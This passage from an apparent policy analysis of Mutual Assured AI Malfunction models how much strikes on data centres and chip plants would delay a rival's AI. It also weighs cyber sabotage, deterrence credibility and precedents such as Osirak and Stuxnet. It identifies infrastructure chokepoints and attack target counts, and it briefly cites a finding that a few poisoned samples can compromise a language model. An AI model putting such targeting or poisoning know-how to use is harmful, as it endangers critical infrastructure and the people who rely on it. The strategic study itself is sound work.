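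The author next forecasts how much compute the United States and China will have. Global growth comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and the author uses Epoch AI data to estimate each country's share and how its compute is spread among sites. For software, the author uses an AI Futures Project model in which more compute makes algorithms improve faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run AIs that help with the research.

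The paper then compares two timelines, one undisturbed and one in which strikes remove some of the compute. The delay is the gap between the dates at which the country reaches the target in each. If strikes pushed the date back from January 2029 to January 2031, the delay would be two years.

### What different strikes achieve

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a rival country's existing compute delays the country very little. Chip production is growing and each generation of chips is better, so every year adds more compute than the year before. New chips soon make up for the lost ones, provided the country keeps adding compute.

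Attacks on chip production cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long. There are only about ten advanced chip factories and packaging plants (which join processors to memory), and the author thinks destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. Hitting just TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced American chips, and its Chinese counterpart SMIC would still delay the whole supply. But these attacks work best early, because by the time there is clear evidence of dangerous AI, the victim may already have most of the chips it needs.

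How long an attack delays a country depends on how close the country was to its target, as a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, adds 150 over the next year, and adds two and a half times as many in each year after that. One attack destroys 90 of the existing units. Another damages the supply so badly that only a tenth of the new chips ever arrive.

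| Time to target without an attack | Existing compute destroyed | New supply cut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| 2 years | 1 month | 27 months | 29 months |

Combining the two kinds of attack adds only two months of delay when the target is two years away, but it nearly doubles the delay from a supply attack when the target is three months away. The strike model has a similar pattern. A combined attack does little to increase the longest possible delay, but it stays effective for longer.

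The most damaging scenario is a sustained campaign in which the attacker destroys 90 percent of the victim's existing compute and then 90 percent of what the victim adds each month. Few chips leave the factories, and most of those are destroyed soon after installation. Each further loss also does more damage, because research slows most sharply when little compute is left.

Even so, in the author's scenarios, no strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed the rival by more than three years. The arithmetic in my table does not show this limit because it leaves out software progress. In the strike model, the rival keeps improving its algorithms on the surviving chips, and an attack cannot undo earlier improvements.

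### Pooling the surviving chips

A government can shorten the delay by taking over the surviving chips and giving them to its leading developer. The author assumes that this company would get 90 percent of the country's remaining compute and use all of it for research. Before the attack, it would have used 37 percent of its own compute to serve customers.

Suppose the country has 100 units of compute and this company starts with 20 of them, using about 12.6 for research. If an attack destroys 90 units, the government can give the company nine of the remaining ten for its research, which then loses less than a third of its compute. In the strike model, pooling compute in this way nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip production.

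An attack on chip production alone can backfire if it prompts the rival country to pool its compute. With all 100 units intact, pooling would raise the leading company's research compute from 12.6 units to 90. The author warns that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI but instead frighten the US government into giving the company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

This result depends on what the government would have done without an attack. The author expects the fears that lead to strikes to encourage nationalisation as well. If Washington would have pooled its chips anyway as superintelligence came closer, the comparison should include pooling both with and without the attack. The attack would then cut the company's research from 90 units to nine and cause a much longer delay. Pooling would also deprive other companies and their customers of the AI services they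 rely on.

### The number of targets

The author estimates conservatively that a serious strike would involve several dozen targets, including data centres and parts of the chip supply chain. A single site might need several hits, because it can have more than one computer hall or grid connection.

*AI Sovereignty*, by Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories, uses Epoch AI's figures to list 11 frontier data centres. The ten in America have a combined computing power equal to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The three largest, belonging to Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, hold 49 percent of that total, and an attacker would have to destroy eight of the ten to remove 90 percent of it. In practice the attacker would have to destroy more, because the list leaves out eight projects with incomplete data and all the country's smaller sites.

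The strike model's author thinks an American attack on China would be very difficult and a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible. China would have more targets to destroy, and its armed forces are less able to fight far from home. China also depends on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, so an attack on the American supply chain would damage its own. If the United States then responded in kind, China could end up further behind than before. This is awkward for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends most on China, as the follower, having a credible threat.

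### What the estimate depends on

The length of the delay may depend most on how fast software improves. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a country that lost 90 percent of its compute and could not replace it would be set back one to two years.

Progress could be much faster once AI systems do all the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of a millionfold increase in effective compute during the first year of full automation, if a company goes as fast as it can. That is six tenfold increases, or one every two months at a steady pace. Losing 90 percent of its compute would then delay a rival by only about two months, if the remaining chips could sustain the same pace.

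A rival probably could not make up for lost hardware with better algorithms. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a shortage of compute partly limits progress in algorithms, so an attack on hardware would slow software too. The more algorithmic progress depends on compute, the closer the delay comes to years rather than months. There is little direct evidence about how strong this dependence will be when AIs do most of the research.

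The strike model also assumes that the victim keeps paying for new data centres. Its author acknowledges that private investors and insurers might refuse, though a government could pay instead. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf discouraged companies from operating there. If investors left and no government replaced them, even a limited attack could cause a long delay.

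The estimate of China's compute is another weak point. The model lowers China's share of the world's AI compute from an estimated 14 percent or so to 9 percent by the time of a strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. If China kept its 14 percent, it would have over 50 percent more compute than the model assumes.

### People, power and stolen models

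The strike model counts only compute, not a project's staff. Skilled researchers could rebuild a project that lost its hardware, and a project could slow down if they left, even with its hardware intact. *Why America Wins* suggests that talent matters less than it seems, partly because compute limits what researchers can do and partly because their discoveries spread quickly between companies and countries.

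Stealing a model could shorten the delay further. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. A Chinese developer that had lost its data centres could then skip much of the work of training a replacement, although it would still need chips to run the stolen model on a large scale.

The model also leaves out attacks on the electricity supply, which Delaney includes among the ways rivals might disrupt a project, and attacks on the exposed cooling units, generators and turbines that the Lowy Institute describes. Such attacks would involve fewer targets, but the owner could restart the chips once power and cooling came back, so the delay would depend on how quickly replacement parts arrived.

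### The Maryland and Sandia model

Clancy and Naugle's model is a diagram of causes and effects that links chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers to a country's power in AI. Each country tries to increase its own supply of these inputs and can try to reduce its rival's. A shortage leads to investment, but new capacity arrives after a delay that differs by input. A country with plenty of chips may therefore still have to wait for the electricity or water to use them.

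A country with spare chips might have nowhere suitable to put them, which would slow its replacement of lost compute. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, which summarises the work, reports that racks of AI chips using more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and that older data centres cannot house them without rebuilding.

Clancy and Naugle do not estimate how long rebuilding would take or how much an attack would delay a rival. They call their forecasts notional and plan to build a numerical version later. Some of their values are arbitrary, such as the five frontier models they assume a country needs to reach a new generation of AI. Their work is more useful for identifying what a delay estimate should include than for checking the strike model's figures.

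A rough comparison is Delaney's forecast, in the previous section, that a sufficiently frightened China would probably delay American AI by at least six months. That forecast covers sabotage in general, so its estimate of China's chances can be higher than that of a model limited to military strikes. The forecast and the strike model are not fully independent, since Delaney advised the model's author.

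### Cheaper sabotage that is harder to repeat

Cyber sabotage avoids many of the drawbacks of a missile strike, and some forms may need little effort. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of corrupted samples needed to compromise a language model stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier American AI company, which would make sabotage easier.

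The length of a training run gives a rough idea of how long one successful act of sabotage might delay a rival. Clancy and Naugle had training times for 13 notable models from 2025. The median was about 65 days and the longest was 135 days, so a saboteur who ruined a whole run would delay the developer by roughly two to four and a half months. Saved copies from earlier in the run would shorten the delay. Corruption that went unnoticed until later, or that made researchers distrust their other results, could lengthen it.

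Repeating an attack is difficult because software makers repair the flaws it reveals, and the developer may disconnect its most important computers from outside networks or screen its staff more carefully. If each success delays the developer by four months, the first attempt has a 50 percent chance of working, and the chance halves with each further attempt, then even an endless series of attempts would cause an expected total delay of only four months. The precautions could add to this delay by slowing the developer's own work.

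Better AI might help either the attacker or the defender. *Against racing to AGI* says that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace is still unknown, so attackers may find new weaknesses as quickly as developers repair old ones. A saboteur who stayed hidden could also keep using the same method, but would have to limit the damage so that it looked like bad luck.

### Is the delay worth the cost?

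Under the earlier condition, sabotage is worthwhile if qTL > K, where q is the chance of success, T the delay in years, L the value of each year of delay and K the cost of the operation. With L at 0.4, as before, a strike certain to delay the rival by three years would be worth 1.2, and one with an even chance of success would be worth 0.6. A one-year delay would be worth at most 0.4, so it could never justify a cost of 0.5.

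An attacker could lose far more than 0.5 by striking a nuclear power. In the earlier example, all present and future benefits were worth 10, so an equal share was worth 5. If the attacker would lose its whole share in a nuclear war, a 24 percent chance of war would cancel the value of a strike that was certain to delay the rival by three years. If the strike had only a 50 percent chance of success, a 12 percent chance of war would be enough.

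Cyber sabotage has a much lower threshold. An even chance of gaining four months is worth about 0.07, so the operation is worthwhile if its downsides for the attacker total less than that. If the chance of success then fell to 25 percent, a second attempt would be worth only about 0.03. The attacker might therefore sabotage a rival once or twice and stop, long before gaining the years of delay that Hendrycks and Khoja want.

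The condition treats success as all or nothing, so it fits a strike on dozens of sites poorly. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 36 sites would have only about a 16 percent chance of destroying them all. It would usually destroy most of them, but the surviving sites would still be valuable because the rival could pool them. For such an attack, qT is better read as the average delay across all possible outcomes.

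If the attacker's aim is to catch up, T should also be the rival's delay minus the attacker's own. If an attack on chip production set the United States back three years and China two, China would gain only one year. A state that wanted to slow everyone down could count the full delay to both countries.

An attack may also lower L. The strike model's author argues that it would make the victim more hostile and push its AI work into hardened sites under military control. The time gained would then be less useful for making AI safe or negotiating limits. If hostility halved L to 0.2, even a guaranteed three-year delay would be worth only 0.6.

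## Would the threat be believed and obeyed?

An attack that delays a rival by a few months is often not worth the risk of war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore has to work mainly as a threat, with rivals holding back because they expect sabotage. For that to happen, a government must recognise when a rival's work has become dangerous, and the rival must know roughly what it must not do. The rival must also believe the threat and prefer stopping to continuing. Critics have raised objections on each of these points, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered many of those objections in September 2025.

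### Knowing when to act

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments watching each other's AI can make two opposite mistakes. Their spies can miss a real advance, such as a new model design, until the rival is already dominant. Governments can also misread ordinary work. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might take this for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage.

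Governments watch chips, computing power and data centres most closely, but Arnold doubts that these are a reliable guide to AI progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers spent on their frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A secret military project would give even less warning than R1, which was a product for public release.

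Each country also has many developers to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American ones working on frontier models, each somewhat spread out. He thinks Chinese developers, though they publish many of their models, are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on hunting for spies. Either government could spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. A company that catches a foreign spy cannot tell whether the spy came to check on its progress or to steal its secrets, so it will probably tighten security and make the next check harder.

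Some invented figures show how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival has a dangerous project. An intelligence service notices such a project 80 percent of the time, but it also raises the alarm in 10 percent of the years when there is nothing to find. After an alarm, the chance that the project is real is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30.

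The thresholds worked out earlier were about 40 percent for war and just over 10 percent for low-cost sabotage, so this evidence is too weak to make war worthwhile but more than enough for sabotage. About seven in ten of those acts of sabotage would hit harmless work.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis worries that an intelligence recursion might run too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. A government that waits until AI systems are doing all the research is acting at the last possible moment. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they expect a recursion to take months to years, which would be plenty of time to disrupt it.

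The escalation ladder would use up some of that time. Suppose a government needs two months to detect a recursion, then spends two months on covert sabotage and two on open cyberattacks, waiting for a response at each stage. It would not be ready to launch a missile until six months had passed. That would leave plenty of time if the recursion takes two years, but would be too late if it takes six months. The government could skip the milder stages, but it would then lose the chance to settle the dispute before anyone used force.

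Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat to encourage inspections, which would improve visibility and let states agree on earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. In the example, if inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 30 to about 81 percent.

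Abecassis finds this reasoning circular. A government needs transparency to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but it is supposed to get that transparency by threatening to punish a rival that crosses it. He suggests that the government could threaten other assets instead, though states have good reason to resist such blackmail, and nobody could trust the information it produced. Ordinary espionage is a less drastic way to begin, since a government that already knows a little about a project can ask to see more.

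The objection about speed is serious only if recursion turns out to be very fast. The objection about misreading applies even if recursion is slower, because extra months do not help a government that is watching the wrong things. Every race has poor visibility, but MAIM needs good visibility more than most strategies do, since it requires governments to attack based on what they see.

### Is there a line to cross?

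Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a developer could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made a similar objection for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields.

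Abecassis explains that a limit on what models can do would be particularly hard to apply because a company could cross it without anyone there deciding to. A company that builds the best model for programming has probably also built a better tool for AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and they can improve a finished model considerably with further training or better tools.

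Hendrycks and Khoja avoid part of this problem by drawing the line at an activity, intelligence recursion, which they define to exclude research that people do with AI's help. A company has to decide to put thousands of AIs to work on their own successors, and doing so would use a great deal of computing power.

The approach to that line could still be gradual. Abecassis expects the speedup that the best models give AI research to grow smoothly. In a hypothetical example, AI might lead 1 percent of a company's research at the start of a year and 25 percent at the end, always under human supervision.

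The company has not crossed the line in Hendrycks and Khoja's definition. But a rival government that knew these figures would still have no obvious moment to object. It could object when AI led half of the research, or nine tenths, or when the supervisors stopped checking results carefully. A company could also keep a few people nominally in charge long after they stopped making real decisions. Foreign spies would struggle to measure AI's share of the research, especially if the company did not measure it itself. Because the change is gradual, the removal of the last human supervisors might be the only distinct event, and outsiders would find that very hard to see.

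Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that a useful line can be vague. Laws often require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word, and they still influence behaviour. Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which have no exact rule for when they would shoot down a Russian jet or drone. Russia would probably send more of them if it knew nothing would happen. Neither comparison fits AI very well. Courts can settle what was reasonable, but rival governments have no judge. AI projects are also harder to observe than a jet, whose position both NATO and Russia can see.

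Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives an argument for vagueness: an opponent can work out from an explicit line how close it can safely go. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. *AI Security Priorities*, which is about protecting American AI from attack, recommends clear red lines but secrecy about how the government would respond.

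A vague threat can make a developer stop earlier, but it also makes an attack more likely. Suppose a company's gain rises in proportion to the share of its research that it hands over to AI, and it loses everything if a rival attacks. If the company knows that the rival will attack at 50 percent, it can safely hand over 49 percent. Suppose instead that the threshold for attack could be anywhere between 20 and 80 percent, with every point equally likely. Within that range, the company's expected gain at a share s is proportional to s(0.8 − s), which is highest at 40 percent. The company stops earlier than it would if it knew the threshold, but there is a one in three chance that it has already crossed it.

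The regular talks and mild early sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could reduce this danger. Abecassis prefers to set limits much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These limits are easier to monitor, but they would hold back nearly all advanced AI, not only the dangerous kinds, and developers would resist them more.

Recursion is a meaningful red line, and an inexact threat can still deter, so the charge that MAIM has no red lines is too strong. The remaining problem is that it is hard to tell in practice when a company has crossed the line, especially if it moves towards full autonomy a little at a time.

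### Would a government carry out the threat?

China would be threatening a country that has a large nuclear arsenal. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They expect a missile attack on a data centre to be more dangerous still. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American officials expected this, the threat would fail.

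Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues supports this objection. He argues that a nuclear state can answer any coercive threat on a sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. He discusses what a country with AGI could force others to do, but the point applies equally to a country trying to stop AGI. The United States could use its nuclear weapons to protect an AI project it considered vital.

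Delaney lists the attacks China might use, from least to most severe: cyberattacks; unattributed damage, such as paying American criminals to cut cables; assassination of leading researchers; conventional missile strikes; and nuclear weapons. He thinks China is much less likely to use each method than the one before it. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set American AI back by years, but hardly anyone would expect China to do this over a training run. In general, the most believable attacks are ones a large project could survive.

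Abecassis has seen this in tabletop exercises, where the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI covertly and both carry on at a slower pace. He has not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development in an exercise, though he admits the sample is limited. Rehman and colleagues argue that, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. The strike model in the previous section assumed only several dozen targets, but its author still considered a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible.

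To be deterred, the target must believe that its rival is both willing and able to sabotage the project. In an earlier example, a project worth 100 that cost 20 went ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage was above 80 percent. That chance is the probability that the rival acts multiplied by the probability that the attack works. If the target puts each at 90 percent, the product is 81 percent, which is barely enough to deter it. If the project is worth 1,000 and still costs 20, the threshold is 98 percent, and the target has to be about 99 percent sure of both. Few threats between governments are that credible, and Delaney notes that China has a history of "final warnings" that led to nothing.

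Supporters of MAIM reply that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually. This is persuasive for the lower levels of escalation, because a government that has disrupted one training run will probably disrupt another. But a long series of cyberattacks is weak evidence that missiles will follow, and American officials might conclude from it that China was afraid to go further.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that attacks on AI could be hard to attribute, because advanced AI could imitate another country's code and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a project can fail no matter who ruined it, which answers most of this objection. Secrecy may even make a threat of sabotage more credible because, as Mueller notes, the threat of retaliation does little to discourage an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But a government that has publicly threatened a project becomes the main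 suspect when the project fails. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may have limited effects.

A threat also lacks credibility if the government making it does not seem to think the danger is real. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is a normal and legitimate activity today, while firing missiles at data centres is not. Leaders would need to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate them before they reversed that judgement. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. An intelligence service could follow a project closely and still misjudge its consequences. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which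 no severe disadvantage is imminent.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the dangers become clear. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930 but later became the basis of nuclear strategy. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages its project is defending itself.

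Governments may well come to see AI this way, and the American debate over strikes in August 2026 shows that some advisers already take the possibility seriously. But attitudes to nuclear weapons changed after two cities had been destroyed, whereas leaders would have to change their minds about AI while the evidence was still mostly a forecast. The self-defence argument is also less useful for deterrence than for justifying an attack, because a country that believes its AI project is peaceful will regard sabotage as aggression whatever its rival calls it.

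Credibility is therefore a serious problem for threats of physical attack and a much smaller one for threats of cyber sabotage. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that states which cannot do enough damage by cyberattack or sabotage may see few other ways to ensure their survival. The leading country could be right that most of a rival's threats are bluffs and still drive a frightened government to war by dismissing them.

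### Why a target might refuse to stop

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a rival might carry on even if it believed the threat, because giving in would harm it about as much as being attacked. Either way, it would lose its AI programme.

This is a problem of compellence. The earlier formula for deterrence compared a project's value with its full cost, which a state that has not begun can still save. Once the state has begun, the money already spent no longer matters to the decision. In the example of the project worth 100, a state that has spent 15 of the 20 can save only 5 by stopping, so the chance of successful sabotage has to be above 95 percent, instead of 80, to make stopping worthwhile. A threat that would have kept the state from starting could therefore fail to stop it a year later.

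A slightly fuller calculation, which leaves out the small remaining cost, shows what else the target would consider. Let V be the value of finishing the project, and d the chance that a state which carries on suffers a successful attack. R is the value of whatever stopping would save from such an attack, such as chips and data centres that the state can use for other work. X is any extra harm the attacker would do beyond the project. Finally, t is the chance that a state which stops will then be safe. The target does better by stopping when

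tR − (1 − t)X > (1 − d)V − dX.

In the case Rehman and colleagues describe, R and X are both close to zero. The left side is then zero, and the right side is positive as long as the attack has any chance of failing. The target has nothing to lose by carrying on and might still succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The threat could lead developers to choose safer methods over especially risky ones, such as recursion. A rival that protected its project against attack would have less money left for research. They also doubt that a state would continue no matter what if it expected a strong response.

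Part of this reply changes the aim from stopping a rival to slowing and steering it. That is a retreat, but it also suggests a demand that is easier to accept. Suppose V is 100, d is 0.8 and there is no extra harm, so carrying on is worth 20. If stopping means shutting down nearly all advanced AI work and saves 40, the target will stop if it thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of being left alone. If it only has to keep people in charge of its research, and so saves 80, the chance only has to exceed 25 percent.

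A demand that a company keep its human researchers in charge of decisions is narrower than a demand that it shut down a data centre, but it is harder to check. An inspector can see whether a data centre is shut down, but would need to know much about the company's daily work to judge whether its researchers were still making the decisions. A government making the threat therefore has to choose between a demand it can monitor and one the target is likely to accept.

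The attacker could instead raise X by threatening to damage the target's economy or armed forces as well as its AI. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need punishment of this kind, because delay alone seems too small a penalty for a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated. Such punishment would also make a wider war much more likely. Its effect on obedience is limited, because a target that expects to be punished even if it obeys has no reason to obey. With R at 40, raising X from zero to 30 lowers the required chance of safety only from 50 percent to about 37 percent. However severe the punishment, the required chance never falls below 20 percent, which is the target's chance of escaping harm by carrying on.

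Risk aversion might help the threatener. Abecassis notes that leaders may refuse a gamble that looks good on average if they will probably lose a huge investment or end up in a conflict. But leaders who think their country's survival depends on the project may see stopping as riskier than continuing.

The objection by Rehman and colleagues therefore holds when a state is told to abandon an advanced project it thinks will decide its future. It is much weaker when the threat is made early, before the state has spent much, or when the state is told to give up only one dangerous method.

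### Would stopping bring safety?

Mueller observes that promises of reward and reassurance have credibility problems too, and cites a 2024 article by Reid Pauly on the "assurance dilemma" in coercion. Its title, "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't", describes a target that expects to suffer whether or not it gives in.

If the United States stopped a leading project under threat and China used the pause to catch up, China would have more to gain from breaking any promise it had made. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes this problem for the leading country, whose current promises may mean little once AI has made it far more powerful. It adds that a government's aims can change when its leaders change or when dominance comes within reach. Both problems apply equally to a country that uses threats to overtake the leader.

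Delaney's partial answer is that a China frightened enough of superintelligence to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If both countries stopped, neither would gain on the other. If China attacked while still racing to develop AI itself, he expects the United States would escalate. A threat is therefore much easier to obey when it comes with an offer of mutual limits, provided each side can confirm what the other is doing.

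The target also has to prove that it has stopped. It can show an idle data centre, but that does not rule out a second project elsewhere or a hidden copy of the model. If the threatener's intelligence is poor, it may attack a target that has stopped. With the 10 percent annual rate of false alarms used earlier, and an attack after each alarm, such a target would have only about a 59 percent chance of getting through five years unharmed. The threatener could be sincere in its promise and still attack by mistake. Any doubt about the threatener's honesty would reduce the target's confidence further, perhaps below the 50 percent that the example of a complete halt requires. Better monitoring would therefore help both sides.

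In the United States, the government would receive the threat, but private companies would have to stop work. Abecassis suggests that officials may let companies race ahead because they fear spoiling the country's chance of winning. Mueller doubts that Washington has much influence over firms unwilling to give up efficiency for security. If work continued, China could not be sure whether the president had refused its demand or was still trying to get a company to accept it. Delaney expects the government to take a more active part once attacks begin, which would make obedience more feasible but also turn a commercial project into a national cause.

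Domestic politics could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to portray negotiation under threat as weakness and surrender to blackmail. In his later review, Delaney suggests that an American government could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. People might believe this if China had made the threat privately, but probably not after a public ultimatum. In that case, a president who was willing to stop might feel obliged to continue.

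## What happened when states attacked or threatened rival programmes?

Governments have attacked each other's nuclear programmes since 1943, when Norwegian saboteurs blew up part of a plant that supplied heavy water to German researchers. These attacks are the closest precedent for sabotage of AI, because a nuclear programme also takes years to finish and could cause a large shift in power. Attacks also hit large commercial data centres in 2026, first in the Gulf and then in Russia.

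### The debate over China's bomb, 1963–64

In 1963 President Kennedy feared what China might do once it had nuclear weapons, though it could not yet seriously threaten the United States. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the American debate. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials went on to study air strikes and sabotage, including raids by teams from Taiwan.

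In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance very little, since American forces would remain far stronger. He thought an attack might delay the programme by a few years but would do serious political damage. In September the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would reconsider if the United States went to war with China for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

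The attack never took place, so its effect can't be measured, but poor intelligence might have made any delay very short. American analysts suspected that a site at Baotou was producing plutonium for the bomb. But the first device used enriched uranium from another plant, so bombing Baotou would not have prevented the test. An estimate in late August had also concluded that the test would probably not come before the end of the year.

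Soviet officials made more use of the same threat during the 1969 border conflict with China, when they hinted that they might strike Chinese nuclear sites. China agreed to border talks but kept its bomb. Many things influenced that decision, but the outcome fits the earlier argument that a target is more likely to meet a limited demand than to give up a programme it considers vital.

### Osirak

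On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

Scholars still disagree about whether the attack slowed Iraq down. Those who call it a success point out that it closed the plutonium route and that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the effects were mixed. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but it had not firmly decided to build one and had no proper weapons programme. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and international inspectors and French technicians would have made cheating difficult.

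After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme and gave it far more money and staff. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom the regime had been detaining, came back to lead much of the work. Iraq now had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower than the plutonium route, and it ran the programme inefficiently. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991. War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

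Hal Brands and David Palkki use captured Iraqi records in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) to show that Saddam already hoped before the raid that a bomb would neutralise Israel's nuclear weapons and let Arab armies fight a long conventional war. He might therefore have eventually ordered a weapons programme even without the raid.

The two views can be reconciled, because the raid made each step towards a bomb more difficult but also led Iraq to put much more effort into building one. The new programme was secret, so inspectors lost sight of the most dangerous work. The net delay depends on how soon Saddam would have started a serious programme without the raid, which cannot be determined from any document. For estimating the effect of sabotage on AI, the important finding is that an attack can change the victim's effort more than its equipment.

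### Resolution 487 and preventive attack

Israel said it attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defence. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to preemptive strikes against an imminent attack, but Iraq would have needed years to get a bomb from Osirak.

On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The Council strongly condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, called on Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The resolution clearly implies that a government may not bomb a facility because of what a rival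 might do with it years later.

That reasoning would cover a missile strike on a data centre to stop a future superintelligence, and probably an explicit threat to launch one. Whether it would cover cyber sabotage is less certain. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment. Corrupting a training run without physical damage might not qualify.

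Resolution 487 is a limited precedent. The Council condemned one raid and imposed no sanctions. It also gave weight to Iraq's membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its acceptance of inspections. AI has no equivalent treaty, so a developer would have no official record of compliance to cite, and an attacker could not claim that the developer had broken an agreed rule. The Council passed no similar condemnation of Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor or of the 2025 strikes on Iran. The United States and China could each veto a resolution condemning themselves or an ally.

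### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of cyber sabotage against a weapons programme. The worm infected the control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, and showed the operators normal readings. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted responsibility, but David Sanger attributed it to both in the New York Times in 2012. It was meant to slow Iranian enrichment without a war, and partly to persuade Israel that bombing was unnecessary.

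David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond (2010), of the Institute for Science and International Security, linked the Stuxnet worm to Iran's removal of about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme vary much more than estimates of the damage. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found that the evidence for a serious setback was inconclusive and that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks.

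Iran's operators spent months looking for faults in their own equipment, unaware of any attack. Iran replaced the centrifuges, improved its security and expanded its own cyber forces, which American officials later blamed for attacks on American banks. It did not respond with military force, which supports the view that covert sabotage carries a low risk of war, but the sabotage did not persuade Iran to stop.

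### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States dropped its largest conventional bombs on the buried enrichment plant at Fordow and on Natanz, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Both governments said they wanted to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

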